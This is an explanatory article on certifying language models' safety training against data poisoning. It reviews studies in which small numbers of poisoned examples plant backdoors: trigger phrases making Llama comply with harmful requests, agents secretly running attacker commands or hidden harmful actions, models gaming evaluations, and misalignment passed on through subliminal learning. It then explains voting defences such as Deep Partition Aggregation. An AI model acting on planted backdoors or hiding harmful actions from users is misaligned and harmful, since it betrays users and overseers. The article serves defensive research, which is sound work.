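# Certified robustness to data poisoning for safety behaviour learned from small datasets

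## What does a poisoning certificate promise, and where does safety training need one?

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. A poisoning certificate is a mathematical proof that one stated property of the model's output, such as labelling a particular photograph as a stop sign, would survive any attack that changed no more than a stated number of training examples. Researchers proved the first such guarantees for image classifiers around 2020 and have since begun to extend them to language models. This matters for AI safety because developers often use a few hundred or a few thousand curated examples to teach a language model to refuse dangerous requests, so an attacker who wants to undo that training has only a small dataset to corrupt.

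The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Some poisoning attacks degrade a model's overall performance, and routine performance checks usually expose them. A targeted attack changes the model's answers to a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch on an image or an odd phrase in a prompt. Targeted attacks and backdoors are the harder problem for safety training, because a model can pass every routine test and still misbehave on the inputs the attacker picked.

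### What the attacker may change

Every certificate assumes a threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change and how much. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that alter only labels, attacks that alter only inputs and leave the labels correct, and attacks that alter both or fabricate whole examples. A certificate against one of these kinds of attack may not hold against another.

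The broadest threat model in common use lets the attacker insert and delete examples, up to a budget. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, measure the size of such an attack by the symmetric difference between the clean and poisoned datasets, written D △ D′, which is the set of examples that appear in only one of the two. Suppose the clean dataset is {a, b, c} and the attacker replaces c with a doctored version c\*. The poisoned dataset is then {a, b, c\*}, and the symmetric difference has two members, c and c\*. Replacing one example therefore counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, and so does flipping one label. A budget of nine covers nine insertions, nine deletions, or four replacements plus one insertion.

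*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) counts changes differently. The attacker may replace examples but may not insert or delete any, and each replacement counts once. A budget of four replacements equals a budget of eight in Levine and Feizi's terms, so readers have to convert published figures before comparing them.

Narrower threat models usually allow larger budgets. If the attacker can only flip labels, the defender can trust the inputs and learn from them. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 300 flipped labels, but against only nine insertions or deletions. Preference data consist of pairs of responses, each pair labelled to show which response is better, so flipping a label marks the worse response as the better one.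 *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) studies an attacker who can only flip labels, and contrasts it with a stronger one who can inject new prompts and responses.

An attacker may also face a limit on how much they can change each example. The limit is a distance between pixel values for images, and might be a number of altered words for text. Guarantees against even these limited edits can be weak. Levine and Feizi point to an early certificate for a training set of 13,007 images of handwritten digits, whose largest reported radius was two pixels, measured across the entire set.

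Backdoors complicate certification because the attacker alters both the training data and the prompt. Rose and Oprea give the attacker a separate allowance for editing the test input. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, grant no such allowance and treat a trigger as one possible result of poisoned training. Under their approach, a certificate for an ordinary prompt does not cover the same prompt with a trigger phrase attached. The altered prompt would need its own certificate, and nobody knows before an attack what the phrase will be.

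### What the proof guarantees

Let f(D, x) be the output on input x of a model trained on dataset D, so that f includes the whole training procedure. A certificate of radius r at x is a proof that f(D′, x) = f(D, x) for every dataset D′ with |D △ D′| ≤ r. The certified radius is the largest r for which the method can prove this. It is a lower bound on the size of attack needed to change the output, so the output may withstand much larger attacks than the method can certify.

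The certificate does not require D to be clean, which matters because a defender never knows whether it is. Suppose an attacker has slipped five examples into the set, and the defender trains on the poisoned set and computes a radius of six for some prompt. The clean dataset lies at distance five, inside that radius, so training on it would have produced the same output. The defender can conclude, without finding any poisoned examples, that the attack did not change the output for that prompt, provided it is reasonable to assume that the attacker changed at most six examples.

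A certified output can still be wrong. In *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, Rosenfeld (2020) points out that if the certified answer is wrong, it would have been wrong without the attacker too. A model that refuses every request, or grants every request, whatever its training data, has an unlimited certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model answers correctly and with a certificate at a given radius. In Rosenfeld's example of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with 4% of the training labels flipped, an undefended neural network did worse than guessing, while the certified classifier kept a certified accuracy of 75%.

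All of these guarantees are pointwise, meaning that each applies to one input. An older line of work offers distributional guarantees, under which average accuracy stays high on test data that resemble the clean training data. This is useful for a spam filter, where a few mistakes are tolerable, but it offers little protection against an attacker who wants one particular request to succeed, because a model can comply with that request and still score 99.9% on average. For most safety behaviour, a rare failure can matter more than average accuracy.

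Certificates also differ in how certain they are. Levine and Feizi's are deterministic because they follow from an exact count, although Levine and Feizi had to sort the training examples and fix the random seeds so that the same data would always yield the same model. Other methods estimate a quantity by random sampling, so their certificates hold only with high probability. More sampling reduces the chance of error but doesn't eliminate it. This error comes from the defender's sampling and doesn't depend on the attacker's luck. If each certificate may be false with probability one in a thousand, a developer who certifies ten thousand prompts should allow for about ten false certificates.

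It is clear enough what a change in output means for a classifier, but a language model can word a refusal in countless ways, and most changes of wording are harmless. Ghitu and Wicker therefore separate two properties. Stability means that poisoning within the budget cannot change even one token (a word fragment) of the output. Validity means that such poisoning cannot produce an output from a set that the defender specified in advance as harmful. Suppose a user asks how to clean a kitchen counter. Poisoning that changes the first word of the answer from "You" to "To" breaks stability but is harmless. Poisoning that makes the model recommend mixing bleach with ammonia also breaks validity, provided the defender's set includes that advice.

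### Proofs and tests

Most defences against poisoning come with no proof. Their designers test them against known attacks and report how many they stop. This approach has a poor record. NIST describes how researchers broke thirteen published defences by designing an attack for each, although those defences were meant for doctored inputs rather than doctored training data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that none of eleven ways of cleaning a poisoned dataset before training reliably removed the poison. The eleven included a filter model that had a full description of the attack and a second model that paraphrased every example.

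A certificate covers every attack within its threat model, including those nobody has invented yet, but it guarantees nothing about attacks outside it. In most of Draganov and colleagues' runs, every example in the dataset came from the poisoned source. A certificate that tolerates ten changed examples, or even a thousand, gives no guarantee against an attack that affects all of them.

### The small datasets behind safety behaviour

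The smallest datasets in use produce steering vectors. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. The raw material is contrast pairs: two texts that are alike except that one shows the behaviour and the other does not. A developer runs both sets of texts through the model, records the activations at one layer, averages each set and subtracts:

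v = mean of h(x⁺) − mean of h(x⁻)

Here h(x) is the activation for text x, x⁺ ranges over the texts with the behaviour, and x⁻ ranges over those without it. When the model is in use, the developer adds a multiple of v to its activations, positive to induce the behaviour or negative to suppress it. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, lists among the method's advantages that it leaves the model's parameters unchanged and needs little data.

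The datasets used to compute steering vectors are small, but their sizes vary considerably. One early technique used a single pair, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi et al., 2026) used 20 pairs per vector for traits such as writing in lower case. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer et al., 2026) covered behaviours closer to safety, including power-seeking and resistance to correction. It used 1,000 pairs per behaviour and computed each vector from 800 of them.

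Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model's parameters. The developer takes a model that already writes fluently and trains it on prompts paired with the responses it should give: a refusal for a harmful request, a helpful answer for one that only looks harmful. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare public safety sets of 1,000 to 334,000 examples. Their own set of 2,400 gave a better overall balance than sets eight to a hundred times its size, though not the lowest rate of unsafe answers. On a Llama model, a 19,000-example set cut unsafe answers to about 2% on average but left the model refusing about half of the harmless test prompts. With the 2,400-example set, the model gave unsafe answers about 4% of the time and refused about 28% of the harmless prompts. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700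 well-chosen examples protected reasoning models about as well as the full set of 40,000 they were chosen from. Anthropic, on its Alignment Science Blog, describes a small set of chats in which its model Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas. Training on these chats brought Claude's misbehaviour in a separate test to zero, even though the test involved operating software tools and the chats did not. Developers therefore often choose small sets deliberately, to reduce cost and to avoid a model that refuses too much.

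Preference datasets are larger. Each example is made by a person who reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. These judgments are usually used to train a reward model, which scores responses, and the scores then guide the language model's training. Some methods instead train the language model directly on the pairs. *LoX* (2025) did this with between 22,500 and 65,600 pairs in the safety training of one Llama model.

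A constitution is a written set of principles used to train, instruct or judge a model. In list form it may have only a few dozen entries, but one sentence can shape thousands of training examples because a model uses the principles to produce or grade other training text. Some constitutions are not lists. Axios, in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), contrasts Claude's earlier constitution, built on explicit principles, with a newer one that relies on judgment. The newer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is a long description of the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends, so it is not obvious what would count as one change to it.

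### How tampering gets in

Even a set of 2,400 hand-picked examples is the work of many people, which gives its developer less reason to trust it. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, the journalist Cox (2026) obtained documents describing projects with more than ten thousand contractors, and spoke to one who lost the job for handing the work to a chatbot. Another, who had rated responses for several AI companies, told Cox of sometimes choosing the worst response on purpose, as sabotage. This is one anonymous account, and the rater doubted that the sabotage had any effect, because hundreds of other people were rating the same material. A certificate would guarantee that one such rater could not change the model's behaviour on a given prompt, if its radius were at least as large as the number of ratings that person supplied.

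Poisoned examples can also enter through shared data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that organisations often gather instruction data by crowdsourcing or from open-source communities and find it hard to vet. Aidakhmetov and colleagues describe how steering datasets and ready-made vectors are shared in a similar way, so a user may download a dataset labelled as harmless formatting without knowing who assembled it. Models generate much of the other training data. Anderson and colleagues remark that developers generate many steering datasets automatically and do not always review them carefully. Draganov and colleagues show experimentally that innocuous-looking text from a model with a hidden bias can pass that bias on.

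User feedback is the one channel with a public record of real attacks. In 2016, Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay, which learned from its Twitter conversations, less than a day after release. NIST reports that at about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter. Both systems kept learning from strangers after release. A curated safety dataset takes in strangers' input this way only if its owner updates it with user ratings.

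These routes differ in how many examples one attacker can corrupt. A careless volunteer might spoil three contrast pairs out of 20, a hostile contractor several hundred preference labels out of 65,000, and a compromised model every example it wrote. A radius of two is therefore a substantial guarantee for the contrast pairs but almost none for the preference labels. The certified property matters as much as the radius. One certificate might prove that no single edit to a fine-tuning set can change any word of a refusal, and another that no 200 edits can turn the refusal into compliance. Only the second would reassure someone who suspects a contractor. How large a radius, and for which property, would be meaningful for safety behaviour learned from so few examples?

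## How few bad examples can change a model's safety behaviour?

In one experiment, 100 poisoned examples were enough to change a model's safety behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that already refused harmful requests, on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The resulting model still refused ordinary harmful requests, but when a request contained the trigger used in the poisoned examples, it complied 96% of the time.

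A successful attack like this one limits the radius that anyone can certify. If 100 inserted examples turn a refusal into compliance, no valid certificate protecting that refusal can have a radius of 100 or more. A developer who wants a larger radius has to train the model differently. The limit applies only to the prompt with the trigger in it. A failed attack sets no limit, because somebody else may find a better attack.

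### Count and share

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size they tested write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They poisoned the data used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents, but it worked with 250, even though those made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers usually described poison as a percentage of the training data. That made large models look safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would need more documents to reach the same percentage.

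The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack on Llama needed. Getting GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, to comply with harmful requests took more poisoned examples than it had for Llama. The researchers could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method. An attack that planted a milder behaviour, answering in a different language, succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

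Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to the Llama results, where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero and n has almost no effect. By this formula, an attacker poisoning a dataset of 100,000 examples instead of 1,000 needs only about three more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The formula's exact form should be given little weight, since small changes to the data yield a different equation. Training settings had a larger effect than dataset size. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. In the language-switching attack on a set of 1,000, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

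The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made a model with access to software tools carry out an extra, harmful action without telling the user. None of their 161 fine-tuning runs reached their threshold of 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Runs commonly reached the threshold from about 1,000 examples. Near the boundary, chance had a large effect. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

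A small number of bad examples can do damage when the attack's goal is less demanding. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, mixed toxic examples into a set of 4,000 ordinary instructions. A 1% share, or about 40 examples, made a small Llama model markedly more toxic in response to prompts in African American Vernacular English, while its answers to the same prompts in standard English changed comparatively little.

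These thresholds may all be too high, because most experiments choose which examples to poison at random and a real attacker would not. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and varied only which examples were poisoned. Across three settings, the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Testing every choice is infeasible, since there are about 10²¹ ways to choose just 9 examples from 900 candidates. A certificate is therefore useful even when its radius is below the measured thresholds, because it covers every choice of examples within that radius.

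### When clean data helps the attacker

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding clean data makes a poisoning attack much stronger, so the number of poisoned examples is not all that matters. In one dataset of 970 examples, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its evaluation after being instructed to do so, and the clean ones showed ordinary answers to an ordinary instruction. A model trained only on poisoned examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when it received the poisoned instruction, about as often as before training. With 20% poisoned examples and 80% clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7%.

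Their explanation is that the trigger and the task always appear together in the poisoned examples, so nothing in those examples links the bad behaviour to the trigger rather than the task. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, provide that contrast. This fits with the Llama experiments, where Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and was refused. Safety datasets contain many such refusals, so they may already provide the contrast an attacker needs.

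### Why 250 documents failed against agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing, which is more useful to an attacker than gibberish. An agent is a model that does tasks by running commands on a computer. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on poisoned text, then trained them further in three clean stages: fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, training on about 9,400 preference pairs, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on 200 command-line tasks.

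Hu and colleagues tried 250 poisoned documents with five combinations of model size and trigger, with one training run for each, and the finished agents never produced the command. With 2,500 documents, the agents produced it on at most 1.4% of prompts. The attack worked well only when poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the corpus, which is roughly 500,000 documents for the 4-billion-parameter model. That model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, and in about half of all individual attempts. This result depended on a trigger that certain users' requests would contain naturally. With a trigger that the attacker had to insert, the 92.7% figure fell to 10.5%.

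The two pretraining studies differ in at least two ways. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish immediately after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues tested for one exact command after three further stages. Neither study planted both behaviours under the same training, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters more.

Later training can weaken a backdoor. In versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo that Souly and colleagues had poisoned with 90 and 180 examples, training on 100 examples of the opposite behaviour cut the attack's success rate below 30%. But in Hu and colleagues' most successful setting, the success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% after the later stages. Their clean data did not contradict the planted behaviour, which may be why it survived. The 750-example floor in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments suggests that the behaviour matters too, since making a model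 take a precise action seems to require more poison than making it produce nonsense. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise warns against reading the 250-document result as proof that so few documents could plant a complex behaviour in a frontier model.

For a small safety dataset, the order of training is probably the more important lesson. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed mostly removed its effect. If the safety dataset comes last, no clean training follows to do this, so the fine-tuning thresholds are a better guide to how vulnerable it is than the pretraining ones.

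### Preference data

Studies of preference data usually report the amount of poisoned data as a share of the dataset. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, October 2024) tested 22 models by poisoning the preference pairs used to train them. In one attack, 3% of the pairs rewarded answers that mentioned a particular company or political topic. When the attack's trigger was present, the average increase in such mentions ranged from less than one percentage point for one model to 82 for another. Larger models were not reliably safer. A second attack poisoned 5% of the pairs to make answers worse in one chosen respect. Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, and honesty scores by at most 12.

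Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poison from 0.01% to 5% and found a log-linear relationship, in which each additional percentage point multiplied the frequency of the planted mention by a roughly constant factor. This exponential curve is nearly flat at its lower end, so at a share of 0.1% the predicted frequency hardly moves from a starting point below 1%. That supports a milder reading than their conclusion that even a little poison can change a model dramatically. They fitted the curve to mentions of a company and a politician, and refusals might follow a different curve.

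Preference data was harder to poison in a later test. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapted the PoisonBench procedure and poisoned 10% of the pairs, but the attack succeeded only 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model. One possible reason is that training on preference pairs teaches a model to rank one response above another, which does not necessarily make it likely to write the higher-ranked one.

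Neither benchmark held the number of poisoned pairs fixed while changing the size of the dataset, so it is still unclear whether the number or the proportion of poisoned pairs matters here. Either way, the poisoning budgets are large. In the largest dataset that *LoX* used, which had 65,600 pairs, 3% is about 2,000 pairs. Since each altered pair counts as two changes, a certificate would need a radius of nearly 4,000 to cover them.

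### Poison that a reader cannot see

Work on subliminal learning suggests that being able to read all of a small dataset is less of a safeguard than it seems. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can pass between models through seemingly unrelated data. They told a "teacher" model to be fond of a certain animal and had it produce unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those lists sometimes acquired the same fondness. They also transmitted misalignment in this way.

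Ordinary prose can also transmit a trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models were trained on a teacher model's faithful paraphrases of other text, after strict filtering. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18 when the text contradicted it. Preference labels can transmit a trait too, though more weakly. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports some transmission when the model choosing between responses had been trained to have a bias, but no significant transmission when a neutral model had only been told to be biased.

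Even careful inspection by hand would therefore miss this kind of poison, however small the dataset. Training a trial model on a suspect batch may miss it too. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,000 number lists from a teacher model told to answer in German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German on 72% of the prompts that contained the trigger.

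*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the effect does not appear when teacher and student come from different base models, but *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* describes the evidence for this as mixed. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a trait can also disappear if the model's standing instructions differ between training and testing. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. That would be only partly reassuring, since LoRA is widely used.

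A developer can still check where the data came from and test the teacher model that generated it. A certificate could also help, but only if the number of poisoned examples is within its radius, and a compromised teacher can supply thousands.

### Measured budgets

The table gives the main results for pretraining, fine-tuning and preference data. Corrupted steering datasets and random label swaps in reward model training data have separate thresholds.

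| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Size of dataset | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, Souly and colleagues | 250 documents | 6–260 billion tokens | Gibberish when the trigger appears |
| Pretraining of agents, Hu and colleagues | 250 documents | 15–100 billion tokens | None measured after later training |
| Pretraining of agents, Hu and colleagues | About 500,000 documents | 100 billion tokens | Attacker's command on up to 92.7% of prompts, given 32 attempts |
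| Fine-tuning, Abbas and colleagues | About 40 | About 4,000 | More toxic answers to one dialect |
| Safety fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues | 100 | 1,000 | 96% compliance with harmful requests when the trigger appears |
| Fine-tuning, Clarke and colleagues | About 194 | 970 | Misaligned answers rise from 6.7% to 15.7% under the poisoned instruction |
| Fine-tuning of agents, Pallakonda and colleagues | About 1,000 | About 1,800–4,200 | Hidden harmful action, often with over 90% success |
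| Preference training, Fu and colleagues | 3% of pairs | One public preference dataset | Planted mentions rise by 1 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model |

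## How does voting among separately trained models give a guarantee?

Voting gives a guarantee because one poisoned example can change only one vote. A developer splits the training data into non-overlapping shards, trains a separate base model on each, and takes the most common answer as the output. Levine and Feizi named this method Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), and the strongest certificates against inserted and deleted images are still based on it.

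### How the method works

The developer first chooses the number of shards, k, and a hash function h, which is a fixed rule that turns any training example into a whole number. Example t goes to the shard whose number is the remainder when h(t) is divided by k. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as h(t).

The hash must depend only on the example itself. Suppose the developer instead assigned examples to shards in file order, the first to shard 1, the second to shard 2, and so on. An attacker who inserted one example at the top of the file would push every later example into the next shard and could change all k models. With a hash, the same insertion adds one example to one shard and leaves the others unchanged.

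The developer then trains one base model on each shard. Training must be deterministic, but neural networks usually start from random parameters and read their examples in random order. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted each shard's examples and used the shard's number as the random seed for training. A seed that depended on the size of the whole dataset would not work, because one insertion could then change every model.

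Every base model classifies each input, and the class with the most votes becomes the output. Ties go to the class with the lower index. The certificate applies only to this vote, not to an ordinary model trained on the whole dataset, so the developer has to keep all k models in use.

The guarantee holds even if an attacker who knows the hash aims poison at particular shards, because it assumes that every changed example lands where it does the most damage. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, note some confusion among researchers about how easily attackers could target shards when the hash is a pixel sum. They propose multiplying each pixel by a random weight before adding, which makes the shard assignment harder to manipulate.

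### The theorem and its proof

Let c be the winning class, n_c the number of votes for it, and n_c′ the number of votes for a rival class c′. The certified radius is

r = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋

where the maximum runs over all rivals, the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and 1[c′ < c] is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would not. In words, the radius is half the winner's lead, rounded down, after subtracting one vote if the rival would win a tie.

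If a dataset D′ differs from D by at most r insertions and deletions, at least k − r shards are identical in the two datasets, because each change affects only one shard. Training is deterministic, so identical shards produce the same models and the same votes, and at most r votes change. Each changed vote can take one vote from c and give one to a rival, so r changed votes narrow c's lead by at most 2r. By the definition of r, the lead on D was at least 2r, or 2r + 1 against a rival that would win a tie, so c still wins.

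Suppose 50 base models vote on a dangerous request, 31 to refuse and 19 to comply. (Real refusals are passages of text, and Ghitu and Wicker have extended voting to text, but this example counts each response only as refusing or complying.) Corrupting six shards could switch at most six votes, which would produce a 25–25 tie. The radius is therefore six if ties go to refusal and five if they go to compliance. Replacing an example counts as two changes and can affect two shards, so a radius of six covers at most three replacements, and a radius of five covers two.

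Even a unanimous vote among k base models certifies robustness to at most k/2 changes, so 50 models can never certify more than 25. That is too few to cover the attack on Llama, in which 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 made the model comply with harmful requests. To cover 100 insertions, a developer would need at least 200 shards and complete agreement among the models, and each model would learn from about five examples.

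### More shards, weaker models

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on three image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic signs). The median radius in the table is the largest attack size at which half of the test images still have a correct and certified answer.

| Dataset | Training images | Shards | Median radius | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of a base model |
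|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | None | 44.52% | 23.20% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% |

More shards raise the ceiling on the radius but leave each base model with less data. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 shards to 250 raised the ceiling from 25 to 125. But each model was then trained on only about 200 images, and the models agreed less often, so the median radius fell from nine to five. With 1,000 shards, the vote was wrong on more than half of the test images, so there was no median radius. The handwritten digits in MNIST are much easier to learn. With 3,000 shards, each model was trained on only about 20 images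 and was right half the time, but the vote was right on 93% of images.

Wang and Feizi ran DPA on a larger problem, 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy on test images was 52.5% with a single model, 35.9% with a vote among three models, and 18.3% with a vote among 16. Accuracy fell less on an easier version of the task, which counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the top 100 guesses, from 97.0% with one model to 83.2% with 16. A choice between refusing and complying may be closer to the easier task, but none of these experiments involved refusals.

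They also suggest choosing the number of shards by dividing the dataset size by the number of examples one model needs to reach acceptable accuracy. If a model needed 100 examples to learn when to refuse, a safety dataset of 2,400 would support 24 shards, and no radius could exceed 12. If the Lethal Dose Conjecture is true, no defence can do much better than this.

### Sharing the data that an attacker cannot change

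If an attacker can only flip labels, every base model can safely learn from all the inputs. Levine and Feizi's variant for this case, semi-supervised DPA (SS-DPA), first trains a network on all the images without their labels to learn features such as shapes and textures. Each base model then learns to classify those features using only the labels in its own shard. The assignment to shards ignores labels, so flipping a label leaves the example in the same shard and counts as one change instead of two.

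On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 shards, sharing features raised accuracy from 44.5% under DPA to 89.0% under SS-DPA, which had a median radius of 392 label flips. SS-DPA also had a median radius of 176 flips and 95.8% accuracy on GTSRB with 400 shards, and 645 flips and 93.9% accuracy on MNIST with 3,000 shards.

In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi gave each base model a single label. The task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and a standard clustering method had already sorted the images into two groups without labels. The labels only decided, by majority, which group was which digit. This classifier was right on 95.5% of test images. Because the labels supplied almost none of the information, every correct answer was certified against 5,952 flips among the 13,007 labels.

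*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generalises the theorem to any dataset that has a part known to be clean. Every base model can use all of the clean part, and only the suspect part has to be divided. The hash can depend on the clean data as well as on the example. For safety fine-tuning, the pretrained model is the obvious candidate for the clean part, provided the developer trusts the text it learned from. The certificate would not cover poison in the pretraining data.

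They also tested the method with scarce labels on Cora-ML, a citation network with seven classes in which only some items had labels. Dividing the labels among 80 shards left about ten in each, and accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single model. They restored it to roughly 70–80% by generating extra labels within each shard. They first spread the shard's labels along the network's links to neighbouring items, then trained a model on the result and added its most confident predictions to the final model's training data. No shard used another shard's labels, so a flipped label could still change only one vote, although it might now cause more errors in that shard's model. The approach reached its limit at about 100 shards, beyond which some shards had no labels to start from.

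A similar approach might help with safety data, since unlabelled prompts are plentiful. However, Gosch and colleagues' method relies on linked items usually belonging to the same class, and prompts have no ready-made links.

### Getting a larger radius from the votes

DPA's radius assumes that every changed example switches a vote from the winner to the runner-up. An attacker can usually arrange this, because each example affects one model and many models vote for the winner. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) makes this harder by giving each example to several models whose votes differ. Finite Aggregation fixes these overlaps in advance, so its guarantee holds with certainty, whereas bagging draws its overlapping samples at random and its guarantees hold only with high probability.

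The method cuts the dataset into k × d small parts and copies each part into d of k × d training sets. Each training set still holds about 1/k of the data, so the base models are about as accurate as in DPA, but there are d times as many. With k = 50 and d = 16, there are 800 models, and each part is used to train 16 of them. Suppose 496 vote to refuse and 304 to comply, the same proportions as 31 to 19. If each changed example were in a part whose 16 models all voted to refuse, it could cut the lead of 192 by 32, and the radius would be six as before. But if at most 12 of each part's models vote to refuse, the others already vote to comply, so each change can cut the lead by at most 24 and the radius is eight. To certify a radius of r, the method adds up how much the r most harmful parts could cut the lead and checks that the total does not exceed the lead.

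*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the votes for losing classes, which DPA ignores. A first vote selects the top two classes, and every base model then votes for whichever of the two it scored higher. Suppose 50 models vote 22 to refuse, 16 to comply and 12 to ask the user a clarifying question, with ties going to refusal. DPA's radius is three. If 10 of the 12 models that voted to ask a question score refusal above compliance, refusal wins the run-off by 32 to 18, a lead that could survive seven changed votes.

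The certified radius is smaller than seven, because an attacker has other ways to win. With six changes, an attacker could move six votes away from refusal, one to compliance and five to the clarifying question. Refusal would then have 16 first-round votes and the other two would have 17 each, so refusal would miss the run-off. An attacker could also get the clarifying question into the run-off in place of compliance and have it beat refusal there. The certificate has to cover the route that needs the fewest changes. Here the radius is five, as long as refusal would also beat the clarifying question by at least ten votes in a run-off.

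The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with k = 50. In the last row, each shard has 16 models that differ only in their random seeds, and their averaged scores determine the shard's vote. An anonymous reviewer of Rezaei and colleagues' paper suggested this setup.

| Method | Models trained | Up to 10 changes | Up to 15 changes | Up to 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% |
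| Finite Aggregation | 800 | 48.85% | 34.61% | 19.90% |
| Finite Aggregation with a run-off | 800 | 51.18% | 37.12% | 22.08% |
| Averaged models with a run-off | 800 | 52.71% | 41.51% | 27.47% |

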